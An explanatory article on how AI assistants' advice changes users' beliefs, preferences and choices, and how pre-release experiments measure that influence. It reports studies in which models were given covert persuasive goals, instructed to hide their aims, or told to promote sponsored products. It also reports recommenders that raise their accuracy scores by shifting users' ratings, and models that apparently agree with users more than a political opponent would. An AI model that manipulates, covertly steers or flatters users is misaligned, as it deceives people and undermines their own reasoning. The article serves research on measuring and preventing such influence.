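# How AI assistants' recommendations change what users want and believe, and whether tests before release can predict it

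## Why advice given at the moment of choice can change a preference

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer questions and requests in ordinary language. People use them to draft letters and write code, and also to decide which laptop to buy, which party's tax plan makes sense, or whether to apologise first after a quarrel. The answer often arrives at the moment of choice, while the person is still deciding, so it can affect the decision. A friend or a shop assistant can also give advice at that moment, but millions of people use the same AI assistant, and the company behind it can change what it recommends to all of them by editing a few lines of text.

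An AI assistant is built on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, the model computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, and it builds an answer by repeating that step. Developers set these numbers through training. They first have the model predict the words in an enormous body of writing, and they adjust the numbers where its predictions are wrong. What appears often in that writing influences the model's answers, so a laptop brand that reviewers praise on thousands of pages is more likely to be mentioned than a newer brand with a dozen reviews. Developers then have people or other models grade sample answers, and they adjust the numbers again to make answers like the highly graded ones more common. This training also passes on the graders' tastes, so if they reward confident recommendations, the assistant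 will recommend confidently. A model can therefore favour one product even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

A company can also change the recommendations without further training by changing the system prompt, the instructions it gives a model before the user's first message. The user normally never sees these instructions. A retailer's system prompt might tell the model to keep answers short and suggest only what is in stock, or it might tell the model to favour one brand. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations with volunteers. One version told the model to pursue the goal with specific manipulative techniques, while another left the techniques out and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Steering means instructing or training an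 assistant to favour a particular option or view, as both versions did.

Pre-deployment testing covers all evaluation of a model before the public can use it. Much of it looks at what the model writes because, according to Akbulut and colleagues, a developer can reliably observe a model's behaviour in advance. The effect on people is harder to measure because it requires human participants, so testers separate propensity (how often a model produces, say, an appeal to fear) from efficacy (how much people change after talking to it).

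### Belief, preference and choice

Suppose a student is choosing between two laptops. She marks each out of ten for screen and battery, and she cares somewhat more about the screen, so her overall score is 0.6 × screen + 0.4 × battery. Laptop A gets 9 for screen and 5 for battery. Laptop B initially gets 6 for both. She asks an assistant, which tells her that Laptop B runs for fifteen hours on one charge, and she raises its battery mark to 9. The assistant then asks where she will be working. She thinks of lecture halls with no free sockets and decides that battery life matters to her as much as the screen does.

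| | Laptop A | Laptop B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| After she learns the battery figure | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| After she comes to weigh battery and screen equally | 7.0 | 7.5 |

She buys Laptop B, and that purchase is her choice. Hardly anyone does this arithmetic in a shop, but it separates the choice from the beliefs and preferences that are easily confused with it. A belief is what a person takes to be true, and researchers usually measure it as agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Her agreement with "Laptop B lasts a full working day" might have gone from 30 to 90. A preference is how a person ranks options, which can be whole laptops or features, such as a few more hours of power against a sharper picture. Researchers can ask people what they prefer (a stated preference) or watch what they pick when picking means giving something up (a revealed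 preference).

In this case, the new belief changed her purchase only once her priorities had changed too. With slightly different marks, the battery figure alone would have changed it. The choice can also change when beliefs and priorities don't, for instance if the assistant never mentions Laptop A. The sales record would look the same in all three cases.

The student learned something true, thought about how she spends her days, and probably has the more useful machine, so nothing in the story is bad for her. But her priorities changed order during the conversation, and a different question from the assistant, such as "Do you edit photos?", might have led her to the opposite order.

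### Preferences that people build while deciding

That last possibility fits poorly with the traditional view in economics, in which shoppers arrive with their preferences in place and advice can only supply missing facts. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) contrasts this view with one in which people form their preferences as they choose, based on whatever the task and setting make prominent. Hoeffler and Ariely write that most researchers hold a position in between, that people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of product. This would apply to someone who buys a laptop every five years, because they are new to the product nearly every time.

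The rival view, that people construct preferences as they choose, grew out of experiments on gambling. Around 1970 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to name a selling price for each, put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had relied on a stored value for each bet, they would have ranked the bets the same way both times. A more likely explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the money, while choosing draws it to the odds. Slovic and others came to call such preferences "constructed". James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne applied the idea to shoppers, who seldom have the time or attention to compare every product on every feature. Shoppers use shortcuts instead, and the shortcut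 they use depends partly on how the options are presented.

The best-known demonstration is more extreme, because the influence is a number that carries no information about a product's worth. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. They could end up having to buy one of the products, under rules that rewarded an honest maximum. Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than those below it, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered $56 on average and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Psychologists call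 this pull towards the first number seen "anchoring".

The students' valuations were not random, though. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. They could rank the products but didn't know how much each was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that a shopper has a range of acceptable prices rather than a single figure. Suppose the range for an average bottle of wine is $5 to $30. The shopper would refuse to buy it at $40 and would readily buy it at $3. At $25, the range doesn't determine the choice, so the shopper decides somehow, and that decision becomes a precedent. If the average bottle is worth $25, then the better one must be worth more. Later choices are consistent with the first, so all of them look as if they came from a settled taste.

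On this account, the first influence on a preference matters most, and the same researchers tested this with unpleasant sounds. Forty-four students heard three different but similarly unpleasant sounds. After each one, they considered an offer to hear it again, then named the least they would accept. One group's offers were 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, and the other group's were the reverse. By the third sound, both groups had considered all three offers, but the group that started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, while the group that started with 10 asked for 45. The first offer had more effect than the latest one, even though it was for a different sound. In a separate experiment with 132 participants, the prices named by people given high and low anchors did not converge over nine rounds of hearing and pricing the sounds.

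One of the paper's own results suggests that the anchor may have changed how students turned a feeling into dollars more than it changed their preference. After a round in which social security numbers had moved the average asking price from $3.55 to $5.76, the students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The anchor had no detectable effect on that ranking. However, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

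The size of this well-known effect is in doubt. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation in 2012 and found only very weak anchoring with common market goods and none with lotteries. The threefold gap in keyboard prices is best treated as the result from one classroom on one day. The case for constructed preferences doesn't depend on that gap, since the gambling results also support it and involved no anchor.

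### When a displayed rating moves the user's own

Unlike a social security number, a laptop recommendation is supposed to be informative. The closest older evidence comes from recommender systems, the software that film sites and shops use to predict how much a customer will like an item, usually from past ratings. The customer often sees the prediction as a number of stars, and later rates the item themselves.

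Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked users of the film site MovieLens to rate films that they had already rated. When the screen showed no prediction, the new ratings were fairly consistent with the old ones. Sami (2009) gives a figure of 60% in *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a university lecture that covers the study. The researchers then displayed predictions that they had randomly raised by one point, lowered by one point or left unchanged. The new ratings moved up or down with the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. Users could, to some extent, detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

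These users were remembering films, however, and a vague memory is easy to influence. In 2011 Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues removed memory as a factor in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*. They had 206 people watch one episode of a television comedy that none of them had seen, then rate it from 1 to 5. A control group of 29 saw no predicted rating. The others saw an invented one, either 1.5 or 4.5, before or after the episode but always before giving their own rating. Some read that the system "thinks" they would give the show that rating. Others read that the system was at an early stage of development and that the figure was tentative. A second experiment used a working recommender and raised or lowered its real predictions, and a third used jokes, with distortions of several sizes for each participant.

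Ratings moved towards the displayed number in these experiments too. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the team's fuller account from 2013, adds that the shift grew linearly with the distortion and depended on how reliable people thought the system was. That dependence distinguishes the effect from the simple anchoring in the keyboard experiment, because it means people were giving weight to a source. Doing so is sensible before watching, when a good system's forecast is evidence about what one will enjoy, but harder to defend afterwards, when viewers have the whole experience to go on.

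Displayed recommendations also changed how much participants would pay, according to ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk summary from a Dutch management institute. Attempts to remove the bias have only partly worked. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number weakened the bias, but no design removed it. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting the ratings afterwards works badly, probably because the bias varies so much across users and items.

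Engineers commonly judge a recommender by how closely its predictions match the ratings users later give. If seeing a prediction moves a user's rating towards it, the system gets a higher accuracy score by changing its users. Engineers can't tell from the score alone whether the system predicted the ratings well or influenced them.

### Persuasion, manipulation, nudging and coercion

The terms for distinguishing welcome from unwelcome influence on a choice are fairly settled. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a belief or an action, whether by good reasons or bad. Akbulut and colleagues call persuasion rational when it relies on relevant facts and sound reasons that the other person is free to examine and reject. For example, an assistant persuades the student rationally when it gives her a measured battery life and says where the figure comes from.

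Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. An assistant would be manipulating her if it said that hesitant buyers always regret hesitating, so that she stops comparing laptops. It would also be manipulating her if it used anchoring by showing her a $3,000 machine first, only to make $1,500 look cheap. Deception is a special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. A nudge changes how the options are arranged without changing the reasons for choosing them, for instance by putting the long-lasting model at the top of the page. Coercion takes options away by force or pressure, as when an employer refuses to pay for any laptop but one.

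Manipulation can lead to a good outcome, as when an assistant frightens a student into buying the right laptop. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count the disrespect to her reasoning as a process harm, separate from any harm in the outcome. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Much everyday advice is hard to classify. An assistant might say only true things about Laptop B and leave out its poor screen, so that each reason it gives is sound but the selection is misleading.

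### What a conversation adds to a ranked list

A search engine or an online shop gives the student a ranked list, perhaps forty laptops over several pages. The order affects what she looks at, and some entries are advertisements, but she can still see the alternatives. An assistant often names two or three laptops, and she may never learn about the ones it leaves out, including the one she would have chosen.

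The assistant also gives reasons, which can suggest what the student should care about as well as how much she is likely to enjoy something. The sentence "you'll be glad of the battery in long lectures" gives her a fact and suggests how much weight to put on it. In the student's arithmetic, a star rating can change the total, while prose can also change the weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

In a conversation, a model can also adapt its language in real time, as Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. If the student objects that Laptop B is heavy, the next message can address weight, whereas a product page would keep describing battery life. They see real benefits for the buyer, since dialogue can help people put vague wishes into words and think through trade-offs, and an assistant could flag a misleading claim or find a product that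 serves the customer's needs more than the shop's margins. But helping someone put a vague wish into words is very close to helping them construct it, and if the noise experiments are any guide, the first wording may have an outsized influence on what comes after.

Finally, a chat doesn't clearly separate advice from promotion. A search results page puts paid entries in their own slots, which users can scroll past or block, though many people are poor at spotting them. In a chat, as Salvi and colleagues describe it, the same model answers the question, picks the products and argues for them, in one voice that users tend to take as impartial. In their experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when a model was instructed to promote it, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search placement, which suggests that this kind of promotion can strongly affect choices. An outsider would need the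 system's objectives and logs, which users don't have, to tell whether a particular recommendation was advice or advertising.

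## How a shift in belief or preference is measured

The 61.2% and 22.4% in the book experiment come from two groups of people, and nearly every published figure for an assistant's influence is a comparison of this kind. Researchers can learn very little from a single change of mind, since the student might have come to care about battery life without any help. But they can estimate the average difference a conversation makes across many people.

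### The standard experiment

Suppose a retailer wants to know whether its assistant changes what shoppers care about. It recruits 1,000 people and asks them to rate their agreement with "I would accept a duller screen in return for longer battery life" from 0 to 100. It then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. The treated group talks to an assistant that promotes Laptop B, and the control group spends the same time talking to an assistant about holidays. Everyone rates the statement again straight afterwards and a month later.

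If shoppers chose for themselves whether to consult the assistant, the ones who did might already be more open to advice. When chance decides, the groups differ at the start only by luck, which matters less as the groups grow. The effect is the treated group's change minus the control group's change:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Say the treated group moves from 50 to 62 and the control group from 50 to 54. The effect is 12 − 4 = 8 points. Nobody talked to the control group about laptops, but the question may have reminded people of a time their battery died. Without a control group, the retailer would have credited its assistant with all 12 points. If the treated group is at 57 a month later and the control group is still at 54, 3 points remain, so 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% of the effect has lasted.

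Many researchers compare only the final ratings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect as the difference between the two groups' average opinions after the conversation, which here gives 62 − 54 = 8 again. With random assignment, the two formulas agree on average. The first rating is still useful because people start from very different positions, and subtracting these removes much of the noise.

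An average effect of 8 points on a rating scale could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in ten moved by 80, so it doesn't show what percentage of people changed their minds. If half the group rose by 20 points and the other half fell by 20, the average effect would be zero even though the conversation had changed everyone's rating.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measures each person's change in two ways. Its 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI answer. "Belief shift" is a × (after − before), where a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it, so movement towards the AI's position is always positive. "Belief switch" records whether the rating crossed the midpoint of 50. Suppose the AI opposes a claim, and one reader goes from 60 to 45 while another goes from 90 to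 75. Both have shifted by 15 points, but only the first has switched sides.

Whether a shift counts as toward or away from the AI also depends on whether participants understood its answer. In 19.3% of responses, participants moved away from the AI's position. This fell to 12.2% when Wu and colleagues measured shifts against the position participants thought the AI had taken, so some of the apparent resistance came from participants misreading the answer.

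### One result as three numbers

Choices need a different calculation, because a person either picks Laptop B or doesn't. If 60% of people pick it after talking to a promotional assistant and 20% pick it in the control group, the difference is 40 percentage points and the ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. An odds ratio compares the odds in each group, which are the number of people who pick the laptop divided by the number who don't. The odds are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 in the promotional group and 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 in the control group, so the odds ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6.

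All three numbers are correct, but readers easily mistake an odds ratio of 6 for "six times as many buyers". An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the choice was to begin with. If 1% of people would have bought Laptop B without the assistant, an odds ratio of 6 means that about 5.7% would buy it with the assistant, which is fewer than five extra buyers per hundred people. The result of the book experiment can be stated as a difference of 38.8 percentage points, a ratio of 2.7 or an odds ratio of about 5.5.

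Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which can't be compared with results in percentage points without the underlying percentages. They also count a "flip" in belief only among people who started on the opposite side from the model, so only part of the sample could flip.

### What the comparison group does

The retailer's figure of 8 points depended on comparing the treated group with a control group that talked about holidays. In the table, the treated group always rises from 50 to 62, and only the comparison changes. All the figures are invented, and every group starts at 50.

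| What the comparison group does | Its final rating | Effect | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing between the two ratings | 53 | 9 | The laptop chat plus the experience of using a chatbot |
| Chats about holidays | 54 | 8 | The laptop chat as a whole |
| Asks a neutral assistant about laptops | 57 | 5 | The promotion |
| Reads a page praising Laptop B | 59 | 3 | What conversation adds to one-sided text |
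| Talks to an assistant promoting Laptop A | 44 | 18 | Two opposite promotions together |

An unrelated chat is a good control when using a chatbot might itself change people's answers. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had its control group chat about travel for this reason, since half of its twelve topics were about how chatbots should behave. A neutral assistant is a good control for measuring steering, because both groups then discuss the same subject with the same kind of machine.

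Comparing a biased assistant with one biased the opposite way produces the largest gap, but that gap alone doesn't show how much each assistant contributed. In the table, promoting Laptop A moved people by 13 points relative to the neutral assistant, and promoting Laptop B moved them by only 5.

Comparing a conversation with static text usually gives a much smaller effect than comparing it with no persuasive message. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4.5 and others talk to the model. The conversation was 3.6 points more persuasive than the message, or 52% more. That implies an effect of about 7 points for the message and 10.5 for the conversation, so the conversation's effect could be reported as 10.5 points or 3.6, depending on the comparison.

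The text given to the control group can even reverse the sign of the measured effect. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that favoured one side, as the model did. In the health experiment, where participants compared two invented food supplements, people who talked to the model when it had not been instructed to manipulate them were *less* likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. The cards were unusually effective in this experiment, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. The experiment compared the model only with persuasive cards, so the result does not show that the model had no influence on health choices.

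A control group can also receive the persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether labels weaken a persuasive chatbot. Its control group talked to the same chatbot as the other groups, but without a label. Support for the chatbot's policy rose by 12.6 points in that group. This is a raw change from before to after, with nothing subtracted for drift, so it is closer in kind to the retailer's 12 than to its 8. The differences between the groups are experimental effects in the usual sense.

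### Ratings, money and later behaviour

People lose nothing by giving a rating, and someone who says they value battery life may still buy the laptop with the brighter screen. Researchers therefore add choices in which participants must give something up. In the policy experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could sign a petition and then give up some of a $3 bonus to support a non-profit organisation. In the health experiment, they could trade part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. Participants learned only afterwards that the organisations and supplements were fictitious.

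In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to donate to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Stated and revealed measures can rank assistants differently by persuasiveness. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Conversations made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour most. Instructions to give information about the issue, for example, had relatively large effects on attitudes but not on actions.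 A developer who compares assistants only by their effect on attitude ratings could therefore unknowingly release the one that has more influence on what people do.

Costly choices don't show why someone made them, as with the student's laptop. A £1 bonus is also an unexpected gift, which people may give up more easily than a month's rent.

Data on later behaviour are even harder to collect. Hackenburg and colleagues offered the donors from the 2026 study a new donation decision about four and a half months later and detected no remaining effect. Outside experiments, people aren't assigned to groups, so researchers have to rely on indirect comparisons, such as matched time windows of browsing data.

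### How the numbers can mislead

Participants may guess what an experiment is about and give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Random assignment doesn't remove it, because someone who has just heard ten arguments for Laptop B can guess the purpose of the next question, while someone who has chatted about holidays can't. Having the comparison group discuss laptops with a neutral assistant reduces this difference.

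Researchers also try to hide a study's purpose from participants. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), three chatbots gave 336 people consistent facts in different moral framings, and the researchers didn't draw attention to the framing. Others check afterwards whether participants noticed the influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that 53 participants found an "immoral" chatbot and an ordinary one about equally likeable and convincing, and infers that they were unaware of the influence. That inference is weak because people can like a chatbot and still know it is influencing them, and a study of 53 people could easily miss a real difference in the ratings.

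A shift that persists is better evidence of a real change. Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed participants five to ten months after the 2026 conversations and found that 1.9 points of the original 12.9-point shift remained. They argue that people who were only trying to please the researchers would be unlikely to keep doing so for months. This suggests the remaining 1.9 points reflect a real change, but some of the 11 points that disappeared could still have been politeness.

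The first rating can also affect the second. A person who has just entered 50 may want to look consistent, or may listen more critically because they know the topic matters. Wu and colleagues marked each participant's earlier answer on the scale when asking for the new one, which makes it easy to repeat that answer. If the first rating simply adds 4 points to everyone's second rating, subtracting the control group's change removes those points. If it makes people more resistant to the assistant, it lowers only the treated group's change, so the measured effect is too small.

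One remedy is to skip the first rating for a random half of participants and compare the two halves' final ratings. Researchers studying conspiracy beliefs have also changed the order of their ratings as a check. Asking for a rating after every turn shows researchers when a change happens, but it means asking the question many more times.

Most participants are volunteers from paid survey sites. In the 2026 study many took part in several sessions, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would never sign up might respond differently. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in Britain, the United States and India, and outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately used 60 policy issues on which an earlier experiment had found strong persuasion, so their average effect would probably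 be lower on issues chosen at random.

Paying participants also makes them more attentive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation and Akbulut and colleagues required five, whereas a shopper can close the window. Suppose the retailer's assistant moves people by 8 points in a test where everyone must talk to it, but only one shopper in ten chooses to. The average shift across all shoppers is then 0.8 points, assuming that shoppers who talk to it respond in the same way as the others would have.

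The requirement probably matters less for people already in the chat. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two turns without losing money, but they stayed for seven on average. Someone who has asked an assistant for help with a purchase may pay closer attention than a volunteer, in which case laboratory results could underestimate the effect.

### When a shift counts as learning

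None of these precautions can show whether an 8-point effect was good for the people whose ratings changed. The retailer's assistant might have taught them something about batteries or worn them down, and their ratings could be the same either way.

An obvious standard is accuracy, by which a shift is good if it brings people closer to the truth. This works where someone can look up the answer. In the fact-checking task by Wu and colleagues, the AI was always right, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. That was clearly an improvement, though part of it could have come from a second look at the question, because the study had no group without AI answers.

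Testers have to check the facts themselves because participants are poor judges of them. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). But testers can't determine by checking facts whether battery life should count for 40% or 50% of the student's decision, or whether a selection of true facts is misleading.

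In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest comparing people's new preferences with the ones they would have developed anyway. Nobody can observe the same user without a recommender, so they approximate that case with a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They then take the items a user chose under the real recommender and value each one twice, by the user's actual preferences and by the natural ones. The differences add up to the user's distance from natural drift. For example, if someone values a political video at 8 after using a feed, but would have valued it at 3 under natural drift, that video adds 5 to the distance.

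Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users, whose preferences they could read directly. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that pursued only immediate engagement. But its items scored −1.09 when valued by users' natural preferences, compared with 2.01 for the other recommender's items. When the researchers trained the long-run recommender to do well by natural and initial preferences too, its natural-preference score rose to 4.57 and its engagement score fell to 5.28. They had designed the simulation to reward changing users' preferences, so the experiment shows that the measure can work, but not how common the problem is in real feeds.

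A random assistant is hard to define, since random advice helps nobody. The nearest equivalent is an ordinary control group, but with that baseline every effect of the assistant counts as a departure from natural drift, including the student's discovery that Laptop B runs for fifteen hours. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they want to flag shifts for investigation, and they expect some of those shifts to be harmless.

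Under a more personal test, based on disclosure, a shift is acceptable if it survives once the user learns what the assistant was trying to do. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr comes close to this. Its 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide that goal. In one group, which saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, support for the policy rose by 13.1 points, about the same as without a label. This is unsurprising, because at least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In another group, which also read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, support rose by only 6.3 points.

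The experiment can't show that the half of the effect that survived was legitimate persuasion and the half that disappeared was manipulation. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence. Some people who read that it was also hiding its purpose may have dismissed sound arguments along with bad ones, while others may have accepted false claims despite the warning. The disclosure also came before the conversation, so nobody had to reconsider a view they had already formed. A closer test would be to reveal the instructions afterwards and ask for another rating. Even then, the student would be judging her new priorities by those same priorities, so the test would miss a thorough enough manipulation.

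Hewitt and colleagues' *DeliberationBench* compares an assistant's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a standard outside the user's own judgment. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* treats the resulting changes of opinion as legitimate influence. If conversations with an assistant move people in similar directions, that counts in the assistant's favour, and nobody has to agree on which opinions are correct.

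Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans discuss them with one of six models, or discuss travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, and the travel group showed no such pattern. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the polls, was essentially unchanged after the AI conversations. The researchers suspect that the models agreed with their users more than a political opponent would have, though they didn't test this.

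Matching the direction of the polls on average is a fairly loose requirement. A model could follow the polls on 64 proposals and push its maker's interests on the last one with little effect on the overall correlation. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large disagreements individually, especially any that would benefit the model's maker, and advise against training models to match the polls. Organisers also choose what goes into the briefing material. Opinions go out of date too, which is why the researchers left out immigration.

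No one has held a deliberative poll on which laptop to buy or whether to apologise first after a quarrel. For advice on questions like these, a tester can still check the assistant's facts and look for any it left out. The tester can also tell users what the assistant was promoting, then ask whether they want to change their minds.

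## How information in a conversation changes beliefs

The student raised Laptop B's battery mark when she learned that it runs for fifteen hours. Facts can also change political opinions and beliefs in conspiracy theories, even though people often hold these out of loyalty or distrust. In the largest experiments so far, facts changed these beliefs more than warmth or storytelling did.

Suppose a man is 80% sure that NASA faked the moon landings, so for him the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a fake. Part of his evidence is that the flag in the photographs seems to be waving. He thinks such a picture is twice as likely to come from a studio as from the moon, so it contributes a factor of 2 to his odds. An assistant tells him that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. If he accepts this, the flag would look the same in either place, and the factor of 2 disappears:

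new odds = 4 ÷ 2 = 2, or 2 to 1

new belief = 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67%

One fact has lowered his belief by 13 points, and he still thinks the landings were probably fake. A second fact that cancelled another reason of equal weight would take him to 50%. Statisticians call this Bayesian updating. Hardly anyone does the calculation, but it shows that a claim can change someone's belief only if it bears on a reason they have, it is new to them, and they believe it, whether or not it is true.

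In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand ran two experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 argued against that evidence. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other (a standard deviation measures how far ratings typically spread around their average). Earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had usually had modest effects, and many psychologists thought that such beliefs served needs other than accuracy. But the experiments couldn't show that the facts were responsible, because participants also believed they were talking to a neutral machine, and GPT-4 was polite, wrote at length and answered their objections.

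### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations on 2,193 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory and described the evidence for it. A model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated it 50 or more. In the first experiment, 1,290 participants had either the standard conversation with GPT-4 or one of seven variants.

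| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| Asked the model to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Asked the model for the shortest replies that would still persuade | 13.8 |
| Described the exchange to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the rated statement | 13.3 |
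| Asked for the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| Asked the model to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the effect was 7.2 points smaller (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4). The model still told these participants that their theory was false, but it used analogies and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked them to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

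Two of the variants checked the measurement. In the original experiments, participants described their evidence before giving their first rating, which could have changed that rating and therefore the size of the apparent fall. When Costello and colleagues asked for the rating first, participants started from a similar level (82.5, compared with 80.5) and moved by a similar amount, so the order of the questions doesn't explain the result. The other variant left participants' evidence out of the rated statement, in case they were conceding a detail while keeping the theory. The man in the example might lower his rating for "NASA faked the landings, as the waving flag shows" just because he now knew about the rod. Ratings fell by at least as much when the statement left out such details.

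The first experiment lacked a control group that discussed something else. It needed one because people who qualify for a study by giving a high rating tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. The second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, included a control group that chatted about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points in the control group and by 14.6 points after the standard conversation. Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

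A third group in that experiment read one message written in reply to their own evidence, without a conversation. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, which Costello and colleagues estimate is 79% of the full conversation's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). The back-and-forth may add something, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it.

These results are less decisive about the other ingredients than the table suggests. Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. If the friendly tone had added 2 points, the researchers would probably have missed it. The version without facts also removed several things at once, including figures, sources, precision and reasoning, so the experiment can't show which of them matters most.

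In an analysis of the transcripts, a model scored the AI's opening messages on 16 persuasive strategies, which the researchers grouped into five families. Belief fell 4.9 points more for each additional standard deviation of factual rebuttal, and 3.2 points more for each additional standard deviation of sources and expert opinion. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. But the researchers did not randomly assign the strategies within a version, and the model may give more facts against a theory that is easy to rebut, which people may also find easier to give up.

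Trust matters too, as we would expect if people have to believe a fact before it can change their minds. Across three experiments combined, Costello and colleagues found that the effect grew by 2.1 points with each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. People with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points relative to a control group. Attacking the source also weakens the effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. A short message that the model was biased against their party made the correction 28% smaller.

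### Persuasion by volume

Policy opinions are a different test, because no single fact can settle whether a tax is too high. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to take and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. These included storytelling, appeals to the user's moral values, and "deep canvassing", a campaigning method built on listening to people's experiences. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing moved opinions less than that basic instruction did.

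The researchers also counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 of these conversations. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of movement. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested, and for 75% among models with their developers' own training.

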